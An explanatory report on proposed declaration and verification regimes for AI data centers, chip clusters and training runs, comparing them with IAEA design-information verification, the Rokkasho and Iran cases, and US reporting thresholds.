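# Declarations and design information for AI data centers and training runs

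## What an AI declaration is for

An AI declaration is a formal statement in which a state or company describes its AI facilities, hardware, training runs or models to a body entitled to check the description. As of December 2026 no treaty requires one, and most work on the subject consists of proposals and treaty drafts. Researchers who work on AI agreements borrowed the idea from arms control, above all from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA collects descriptions of nuclear plants from states and sends inspectors to compare each plant with its description, a practice called design information verification. If states agreed to allow some AI projects and not others, somebody would have to be able to tell which projects were allowed, and the owner's own account is the obvious place to start.

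### The equipment and the units

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. AI data centers hold AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel; Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. A cluster is a set of such chips networked closely enough to work on one computing job. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, keep the two terms apart: the cluster is the equipment, the data center is the facility, and one facility may host several clusters. (They also stretch "cluster" to cover chips spread over many places under one owner's control, which matters later for hidden capacity.)

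A training run produces a model. Chips process data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In pre-training, the first stage and usually the largest so far, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Post-training then uses smaller, selected datasets and rewards for good answers to turn the model into a useful assistant or agent. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests. The same chips can do all of this, which is a major reason to want a declaration.

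FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a job, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can perform them. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format common in training. Real runs reach only a share of the peak, their utilization. So 10,000 H100s that run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Clusters mix chips of different speeds, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The usual unit for a site's electrical power is the megawatt, or one million watts. One H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the 10,000 in the example need about 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

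### Why a threat needs exceptions

One argument for declaring a project starts from the risk of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state that is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state may gain a monopoly on power if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Its rivals lose either way, so they have reason to disable the project before it finishes. They could start by spying, then use insiders or hackers to covertly sabotage the training run, then openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at it, though the three authors think that last step is probably unnecessary. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and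 argue that the AI powers are already in it. They estimate that building a data center underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

On this account, a state can expect an attack if *any* rival believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. Rivals have little evidence on which to base that judgment. In satellite images, a data center used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to train the next model. If rivals threaten both, the threat loses most of its force, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it builds gains nothing by holding back. To deter the dangerous project, rivals must also credibly promise to leave other projects alone, and they can only keep that promise if they can tell the dangerous project from the others.

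Hendrycks and his co-authors recognize this problem and argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spies alone. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed overflights to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that AI systems could inspect a site and reveal only whether it is making new destabilizing models. They describe all this in just a few paragraphs. A declaration is one way to add the missing detail, since an inspector needs a claim to test.

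The strength of the deterrence argument is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but warns that it risks military escalation and would more plausibly slow AI progress than halt it for good. If developers hardened their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only ballistic attack would remain as a threat, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. If anything, this objection seems to make it more urgent to distinguish the projects rivals should spare, because a mistaken missile strike would kill people rather than spoil some weeks of work, as a mistaken cyberattack would. However, a list of which sites to spare would also reveal where all the sites are.

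The need for declarations does not depend on MAIM, though. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an international agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research while keeping current, safe applications available. They make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium partly because they think a treaty nobody can verify would be ineffective. Both groups want declarations, though they disagree about most other questions in AI strategy. Baker and colleagues add a commercial motive. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to over a dozen countries, which affects harmless uses as well as military ones, and buyers who could prove what their chips were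 doing might give it a reason to ease those restrictions.

### Declared and undeclared uses

A dangerous project and a harmless one can file the same form, so self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the reporting duties that the EU, the US and China have introduced. Baker and colleagues give the clearest account of what outside verification would have to cover. They adapt a framework that the IAEA uses and describe an exchange between a Prover, which wants to show that it follows the rules, and a Verifier, which wants to find out whether the Prover does. The Verifier must check that the *declared* uses of large-scale computing comply and that there are no *undeclared* ones. Each of these checks splits in two, which leaves four questions.

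- Did the owner do what it declared? A company might report one training run and carry out another.
- Does the declared activity obey the rules? An owner can report honestly and still be in breach, for example by openly deploying a model that lacks a required approval and hoping that nobody notices.
- Did the declared clusters do anything else? Chips on the list can work on jobs that are not.
- Are there clusters that nobody declared, either in a corner of a known data center or on a site of their own?

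If all the answers are satisfactory, it follows that every large-scale use of AI chips complies. In practice, the Verifier has only some degree of confidence in each answer, and Baker and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence might be enough.

Arms controllers distinguish the *correctness* of a declaration (what the owner declared is true) from its *completeness* (the owner declared everything it had to). The first question in the list concerns correctness and the last two concern completeness. The second concerns neither, since a declaration can be true and complete and still describe a forbidden project. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting a declared address and comparing what they find with the declaration. Completeness is harder to test because they have to rule out omissions across a whole country without knowing where to look.

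The difference matters because a rational violator will choose the violation least likely to be caught. Suppose that inspectors would catch a false training report nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only three times in ten. The violator would build the hidden cluster, so the regime as a whole would catch violations only about three times in ten, however good the training checks are. Baker and colleagues call the question with the weakest checks the "weak link" for this reason. They also note that an owner could commit small violations under several headings, each below the limit, that together amount to a large one. To prevent this, they propose a margin, such as setting the limit under each heading at half of the limit that the agreement is meant to protect.

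Baker and colleagues propose that owners and users of large clusters declare what they own and what they do with it. Declarations about use would include model weights, training and usage data, and training code. Because these are an AI company's most valuable secrets, the owner would submit them through technology that lets a Verifier run agreed tests without seeing the contents. The duty to declare would start with projects that use thousands of high-end chips over several months. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips because electricity has countless other uses, and algorithms and datasets take up so little space that inspectors would have to intrude much further to find them. The threshold leaves out smaller projects, and they concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

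A declaration has some value even before anyone checks it. Where there is a duty to declare, a rival who discovers an undeclared cluster has found a breach, whatever the cluster was for. Without that duty, the rival has only a suspicion. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate with the Verifier as a violation in its own right, and that states could presume it hides a worse one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

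### What a certificate could claim

If the checks go well, the verifying body could issue a certificate, though realistically a narrow one. It might state that a named site holds 20,000 H100-equivalents, that between two dates those chips carried out the declared training run and no other job above the agreed size, and that the finding lapses in six months unless inspectors renew it. These limits are needed because owners add chips, and a few weeks of further post-training can change what a model can do. The rules also become outdated. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier over time as manufacturers produce more and faster chips and developers find more efficient algorithms, so that a given number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year.

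A certificate of this kind could not show that a model is safe, so a rival would be wrong to read "certified" as "harmless", and a developer would be wrong to advertise it that way. Inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, or that the model scores below a certain mark on a test for dangerous skills. But that would not show that either limit has anything to do with the danger. Baker and colleagues leave that question open and count writing good technical rules among the field's unsolved problems.

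Company audits can also be taken to show more than they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to standardise what auditors can and cannot conclude from different audits. The first level is a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The paper also proposes that auditors examine the organisation as well as individual systems, including how it uses its models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions, none of which is covered by a certificate about a site, its chips and one run.

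### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding international regime for AI declarations exists. The closest thing to a start is a dialogue between the United States and China, which has not publicly addressed declarations. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese economic chief He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Days later both governments published texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation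 On AI* (2026) quotes. Both texts provide for a dialogue about risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and a further exchange by November. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text refers to AI.

The US and China produced more statements than results in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that Bessent said in a speech that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi,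 but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. None of the published outcomes requires either government to declare a data center, a chip or a training run. A declaration would describe a project while there is still time to object, whereas an incident channel is for reporting something that has already gone wrong.

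Neither the US nor China could simply start making declarations, because a government can declare only what it knows. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some US states have passed such laws, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Chinese regulators have more power on paper. They may inspect training data and algorithms, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but the rules apply once a company offers a service to the public and give no outside evaluator a continuing presence inside a laboratory.

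The technical outlook is better than the diplomatic one, though it depends on further work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special-purpose verification hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that most of the technical methods could be circumvented until more research is done. They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews the closest to ready. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in a 2026 report that Washington use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

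On November 24, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on the same problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that another party can check. It discusses three ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers describe these as complementary but not equally mature, and they expect practical arrangements to need more research and testing, as well as involvement from public authorities and industry.

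Some goals are easier to translate in this way than others. Baker and colleagues give the example of a duty to stop developing a model while it poses unmanageable risks. The goal is vague, but a breach would leave evidence to look for, namely a new model with higher performance and a suspect training history. A limit on military models is harder to translate. A rule could restrict the use of weapons data in training, but a small model is often enough for a narrow military task, and the run that produces it may be too small to require a declaration.

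## How the IAEA collects and verifies design information

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Each of these states signs an agreement with the IAEA that follows a model text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 8 of the model covers information about nuclear material and the features of facilities that matter for safeguarding it. Under paragraphs 42 to 48, the state supplies design information and reports changes, the IAEA examines this information, and inspectors may visit the facility to verify it. A technical annex called the subsidiary arrangements sets the exact deadlines, and one code in it later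 became the subject of a long dispute with Iran.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists four kinds of design information: a description of the facility; the form, quantity, location and flow of its nuclear material; the facility's layout, including the features that contain the material; and the operator's procedures for tracking the material. Inspectors check this information and plan the rest of their work around it, so flaws in it weaken later inspections as well as the first.

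### The questionnaire

The operator of a nuclear facility gives its design information on a standard form, the design information questionnaire, which the national nuclear authority passes on to the IAEA. The IAEA has different versions for different types of facility. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) adapted one of these versions for its *Critical and Sub-Critical Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), which is for critical assemblies, small experimental reactors that researchers use to study chain reactions. It has 45 questions under six headings.

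| Heading | Questions | Examples of what the operator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 12 | Owner, purpose, status, construction dates, site maps, layout drawings |
| General storage data | 3 | Number of assemblies, maximum power, coolant |
| Description of nuclear material | 22 | Weight and enrichment of the fuel, how to identify each piece, its routes through the building |
| Protection and safety measures | 2 | Physical protection, safety rules for inspectors |
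| Accountancy and control | 4 | Bookkeeping, stocktaking, measurement methods |
| Post-operational information | 2 | Closing dates, plan for removing or disabling essential equipment |

The design information questionnaire has one box for the facility's purpose and 22 questions about its nuclear material. The operator must also supply up to 14 further details for every measuring point, including the size of the random and systematic errors in the readings. An operator can write anything in the purpose box, but a false account of the fuel is harder to keep up because inspectors can count and measure the fuel.

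The procedure depends on the quality of these answers. Durst, Metcalf and colleagues (2009) recount in *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* that the United States once gave the IAEA model answers to help standardize responses. By the time of the workshop, a meeting of specialists from the US national laboratories, those models were thirty years old and needed replacing. A state must also submit an updated form whenever an operator plans a modification that matters for safeguards or significantly changes how it runs the facility.

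### From the papers to the plant

An IAEA official, the facility officer, first examines the answers at a desk, comparing them with engineering drawings, photographs, test data and magazine articles to find errors, gaps and contradictions. The officer sends any questions to the operator through the national authority, and also writes a plan for verifying the design at each phase of the facility's life. The IAEA's manual has codes for 16 types of check, which range from the siting of the building to signs of undeclared operations.

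During this examination the IAEA draws up the essential equipment list. It covers the equipment, systems and structures that the facility needs to operate as declared, and anything else that could affect its function, capabilities or the amount of material it holds. Inspectors use the list to estimate capacity and later to spot significant changes, such as a large new tank in a reprocessing plant. The IAEA also has to maintain the list, and in 2009 Durst and his co-authors thought that it should update its lists.

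The design information also determines where inspectors measure. The IAEA divides a facility into material balance areas and chooses key measurement points where material enters, leaves or sits in storage. For each area, it then does a calculation much like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would be zero. In practice it never quite is, so the IAEA has to decide whether measurement error explains the difference. Its benchmark for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount within a month, with 95% confidence.

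Detecting that 8 kg of plutonium is missing is very hard at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) gives figures for a small German plant that handled around 30 tonnes of fuel a year, measured by heavy-metal content, and produced around 300 kg of plutonium. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan has a planned throughput of 800 tonnes a year, which at the same ratio would yield about 8,000 kg. A measurement error of 1% over the year would amount to 80 kg, ten times the amount inspectors are looking for. So the IAEA can't rely on the material balance alone. It adds seals, cameras and radiation monitors, and to place them it must know every route by which plutonium could leave, including the scrap and waste streams.

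Inspectors start visiting the site during construction. They confirm its location with satellite positioning and sometimes satellite images, and check the building's dimensions with tape measures and laser distance meters. They compare its footprint with those of similar plants to roughly estimate its capacity. Inside, they look closely at basements, pipe trenches, connecting corridors and anything else that could hide an extension of the process. All of this is much easier before the builders pour the concrete and close the walls. During commissioning, inspectors watch the operator calibrate its instruments, and once all the safeguards equipment is in place, they look for ways someone could defeat it.

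Once the plant is running, the IAEA verifies the design again at least once a year, usually during the annual stocktaking. Inspectors deliberately check only a few of the plan's objectives on each visit, and their knowledge of the plant builds up over the years. They also return when the plant enters a new phase or a modification changes its capacity. The IAEA keeps the right to verify the design after the plant closes, until it accepts that the facility is decommissioned for safeguards purposes. This is why the British form includes a question about removing or disabling essential equipment.

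### Laser scans at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant was the largest test of this procedure. The IAEA began to study it in 1987, and in the mid-1990s its inspectors read the drawings at the operator's office in Tokyo, on a computer in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the Japanese authorities had sealed. Construction started in 1996. Many process buildings have up to four basement levels, so inspectors checked the depth of the excavations before any concrete was poured. They visited about every three months at first, then monthly once workers began installing pipes and tanks.

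Johnson and Ehinger report that the IAEA could not verify every relevant design feature, so it ranked the features by importance and used the rank to decide how many to verify, from all of them down to a small random sample. It also ranked the process tanks. Inspectors need a calibration to convert the level of liquid in a tank into a volume, so the operator fills the tank in known steps and records the readings. The IAEA judged that slightly fewer than 100 tanks mattered for safeguards. For the least important of these, it used the operator's calibration data. For more important tanks, inspectors watched at least one full calibration and recorded the data themselves, and for the most important they inspected three calibrations.

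The harder task was to make sure nobody changed anything after the inspectors left. Plutonium is separated in cells, thick-walled rooms that become too radioactive to enter once the plant is running. Inspectors therefore rechecked a random selection of cells just before the builders closed them for good.

The IAEA also asked the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for a tool that could record a room precisely. The result was a scanner that sweeps an infrared laser around the room and calculates the distance to each surface from the time the reflection takes to return. Inspectors used it at Rokkasho from about 2002, having previously relied on tape measures, sketch pads and Polaroid cameras. Jung, Lebrun and colleagues, in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, explain the method:

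1. Inspectors scan the room from several positions and merge the scans into a three-dimensional reference model.
2. They compare the model with the operator's drawings or computer design files.
3. On a later visit they scan the room again, not necessarily from the same positions.
4. Software calculates how far each surface has moved and highlights every change above a threshold that the inspector sets.

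Durst and colleagues report that a scan took less than five minutes, reached 50 meters at first and 80 meters later, and captured detail of about a millimeter. The software flagged changes of about a centimeter or less.

The scanner was impressively precise, but it could only record surfaces in its line of sight. Pipes and tanks blocked the beam, as did scaffolding and tarpaulins during construction. It could not scan the inside of a tank or a concrete wall, and inspectors could not take it back into a cell that had become highly radioactive. The automatic comparison worked only between one scan and another. To check whether a room matched the declared design, inspectors themselves had to compare the scan with the drawings, and many had never learned to read engineering drawings. Merging scans of a crowded cell also took a long time. Because the images were so detailed, the Japanese authorities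 and the operator made sure no hard disks left the site, so inspectors analyzed the scans in an office at the plant.

In 2009 the IAEA owned three of these scanners, one of them permanently at Rokkasho, and had trained about 40 of its roughly 250 inspectors to use them. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors have scanned new tunnels since 2014 at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent fuel. They record each tunnel section with a high-precision scanner after excavation and use faster mobile scanners to look for later changes.

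### When a state has to declare

The usefulness of design information depends heavily on when the IAEA receives it. When the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969, the plant was already running. Afterward, states did not have to submit the questionnaire until about six months before a facility started up. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, point out that by then the building was complete and probably well into commissioning, so the operator had to fit any safeguards equipment into a finished plant. At Tokai, Japan's earlier reprocessing plant, these late additions were either unusable or inadequate.

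The original Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements required states to provide design information "normally not later than 180 days" before nuclear material first arrived. A large plant can take ten years to build, so a state could follow the rule and still go more than nine years without reporting it. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors called on states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. The modified Code 3.1 puts this into the subsidiary arrangements. A state must report a facility when it decides to build it or authorizes its construction, whichever comes first, and must add detail as the design develops.

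Early design information only helps if inspectors know what to do with it. The IAEA received the preliminary design of Rokkasho very early, but Johnson and Ehinger report that the agency could not yet specify what equipment it needed. The operator had signed contracts that made design changes very difficult. The IAEA also started too late on the software for combining its measurements, which forced changes to the format of the operator's declarations.

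### Iran

Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the 180-day rule. In September 2009, it told the IAEA that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Within days, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly accused Iran of having built the plant in secret. Iran answered that it had reported early, because the plant would not receive nuclear material for well over 180 days. The IAEA held that the modified code still bound Iran, which made the report years late.

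Both sides agreed that Fordow was a half-finished plant inside a mountain, but they disagreed about which deadline applied. The plant's discovery proved a breach only under the modified code. Neither rule would have led to that discovery, which Western governments credit to their intelligence services.

Iran resumed applying the modified code under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped on February 23, 2021. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, November 12, 2025), the Director General maintains that a state cannot suspend the code on its own, because the safeguards agreement allows changes to the subsidiary arrangements only if the state and the IAEA both agree. Iran had publicly announced several new reactors without sending the IAEA their early design information. Among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only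 Iran was not applying the modified code.

On June 12, 2025, Iran notified the IAEA of another new enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA asked for immediate access to examine and verify the design, and Iran agreed. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. Five months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it held nuclear material, or whether the attacks had damaged it. If Iran had followed the modified code, the IAEA would have received a preliminary design when Iran decided to build the plant.

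The attacks, which the United States joined on June 22, also interrupted verification at the facilities that the IAEA knew well. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. By early September Iran had sent no updated questionnaires. That month Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and by November 12 inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant and to four facilities in Tehran. They had not entered any of the seven facilities that the IAEA judged the attacks had affected, all of which held declared nuclear material. Iran had also not submitted the report on those facilities that its safeguards agreement requires.

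The IAEA had also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. It estimated that on June 13 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, nearly all of which it had verified. That is enough for about ten bombs, at the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kg of uranium-235 each.

All seven of the attacked facilities were on Iran's declared list, which might make a government wary of declaring its AI data centers. The declarations probably didn't reveal the targets, since the main sites had been public knowledge for years, but they didn't protect the facilities either. Under a deterrence arrangement such as MAIM, the rivals themselves would have to promise to spare declared projects, because a verifying body can report that a project complies but can't stop anyone from attacking it.

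### How much of this carries over to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programs and looks for counterparts in AI model development and computing hardware. She assesses the feasibility of each based on its technical complexity, whether it would require several countries to cooperate, who would be willing and able to introduce it, and how long that would take. She discusses three of the tools at length and gives each a different overall rating.

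- **High:** a database of open sources. The IAEA's own system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard what it finds. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission.
- **Medium:** voluntary reporting. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI developers could similarly expand the system cards that they already publish with new models, but this depends on their goodwill.
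- **Low:** an inventory of physical stock. Nuclear operators must itemize all the material at a facility, and data center operators could submit a confidential list of their hardware. For this, a central body would need the power to demand the list.

The inventory comes closest to a declaration. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound but rates it low because the body it would need does not exist. A treaty that created one would remove the main obstacle. The ratings therefore reflect what people could start on now much more than which tools would work best under an agreement. Krawec also thinks the IAEA's system works because its analysts compare what states report, what inspectors find and what other sources reveal. Such comparison seems just as useful for AI.

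The analogy is weaker for design information itself. The pipes and tanks of a reprocessing plant limit what it can do, and converting it to another use generally requires construction that inspectors can see. The owner of a data center can change what the chips are used for by changing the software, without altering the building. A verified floor plan would help inspectors estimate how much computing a site can do, but would be very little help in determining what the site is doing. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem because an operator can run undeclared material through a declared plant, so they look for undeclared operations as well as undeclared pipes.

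Data centers also change much faster than nuclear plants. A yearly check suits a plant that took a decade to build and runs for several more, but the owner of a data center can replace thousands of chips within months, so a yearly visit might find a different cluster each time. Laser scanning would have limited use. A scanner that detects movements of a centimeter would detect a new row of racks, but it would miss faster chips inside the same metal cases, just as the Rokkasho scanner missed whatever was inside a tank.

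The biggest difference is probably that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. The stocktaking equation works because material that leaves one place must turn up in another. Somebody who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no balance would show a loss. But chips are physical objects and can only be in one place at a time. The IAEA distinguishes countable items, such as fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as liquids and powders, and chips clearly belong with the items. In principle inspectors could count 20,000 chips exactly, which they could never do with plutonium in solution. Nuclear accounting may therefore even be easier to apply to AI hardware than to a reprocessing plant.

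Inspectors could also try to draw up a balance for computing work by comparing what a cluster could have done over a year with the jobs its owner declared. This has the same problem as the plutonium balance. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a 1% error in the estimate would leave room for an undeclared job of more than 10^24 FLOP. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the jobs the agreement is meant to catch.

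### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Politicians, AI executives and researchers have argued for years about whether to create an IAEA for AI. Krawec takes no position but reports that critics have often dismissed the idea as unworkable. She cites an article in which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for AI. According to Krawec, critics usually consider the organization as a whole and point to differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. She responds by examining the IAEA's tools one at a time, since some of them don't depend on measuring nuclear material.

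The IAEA has inspected plants run by private companies, which is a fairly good answer to the objection that it deals with governments while private companies build AI. West Valley was a commercial plant, and the power companies that sent fuel there usually had independent agents watch the important measurements, because the results determined the financial settlement. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the agents recorded readings for themselves and later sent samples to their own laboratories, and the IAEA eventually adopted the same practices. A company also operates Rokkasho. In both the United States and Japan, the state acted as an intermediary between the company and the inspectors, and a national AI authority could do the same.

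Iran gives the critics a strong case on enforcement. The IAEA repeatedly reminded Iran that the modified code was binding, but Iran still didn't apply it. The Board formally found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, a day before the attacks began. A defender of the model could fairly answer that the IAEA's job is to supply evidence and that enforcement is up to governments. But the IAEA knew less about Iran's uranium after the attacks than before, so the attacks also destroyed some of the evidence. The implications for AI are unclear because nobody knows how Iran's program would have developed without inspections.

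The IAEA model has a further limit that better tools would not fix: the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept safeguards through voluntary offers, and the IAEA has to allow for the possibility that such a state will withdraw material without telling it. Inspectors never had the right to inspect the American plants that made plutonium for weapons. An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China first of all, and neither has ever had to open its whole nuclear program to design verification. The IAEA's experience shows how inspectors can check a complicated plant in a country that has accepted inspection, but for inspections between rival great powers, negotiators would have to look to arms-control treaties such as New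 START. Under that treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles and inspected each other's bases.

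## Declaring a facility and its cluster

Before the United States and China could exchange data on AI clusters, as the United States and Russia did on missiles, they would have to agree on the size at which a cluster must be declared. They would need this threshold because the number of AI chips in one place can range from one under a desk to hundreds of thousands on a single campus. Two texts specify thresholds, which differ by a factor of about 6,000.

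### A low trigger and a high one

The low number comes from the treaty draft that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the draft, any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster", and the state must ensure that it is housed in a declared facility open to inspection. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a building with three servers exceeds the threshold.

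The high number comes from the US Commerce Department. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and computing power. The department sent a compulsory survey to AI developers in January 2024 and published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. A company would have had to report a cluster if its theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 operations per second and its machines had network links faster than 300 Gbit/s. Biden's order had set the network speed at 100 Gbit/s, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted. At the MIRI draft's figure of 990 trillion operations per second for each H100, the computing threshold equals about 101,000 H100s.

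Companies would have emailed the department every quarter about any such cluster that they had acquired or planned to acquire in the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions. They would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. The rule's list of topics for these questions was nearly all about AI models, such as how companies trained them, who held the weights and how the models did in safety tests. The list left out each cluster's location and computing power, which Biden's order had required companies to report, but it was only a minimum, so the department could have added them.

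The rule seems to have stalled. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), an advocacy group, asked the department to withdraw it, arguing that it would burden developers and threaten proprietary information. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which the rule was supposed to carry out. The rule stayed on the department's agenda at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, describes the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

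In early 2026 the department also used computing capacity to set the tiers in a draft system of export licences. The lowest tier covered shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The draft would not have created a register of American data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that it disappeared from the government's tracking site within weeks.

### What each trigger costs

Scher and his co-authors chose their trigger by working backward from the training runs they want to prevent. Their draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. A cluster just below the American trigger would need about seven hours, even with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization. The American trigger would therefore be useless for an agreement that tries to stop training at that scale. But a high trigger was reasonable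 for the Commerce Department's purpose, which was to learn which companies could build the most advanced models.

A high trigger also keeps the reporting burden low. The department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its thresholds and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is little for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s. But facilities below the trigger stay off the list, and an owner who prefers not to report can stop at 100,000 chips or split a larger cluster between two sites.

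The low trigger leaves much less room for that, but it reaches many more owners. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the trigger would not cover hobbyists, but it might cover a university department or a small company. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcement would be hard. They think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The low trigger would also produce false alarms. If a hospital forgot to report three servers, its country would be in breach, and a suspicious rival could not easily tell whether the omission was careless or part of a secret program.

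One compromise is for states to declare their largest sites first. Scher and his co-authors sketch a version in which states declare all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 within the next 30 days, with smaller sites to follow. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

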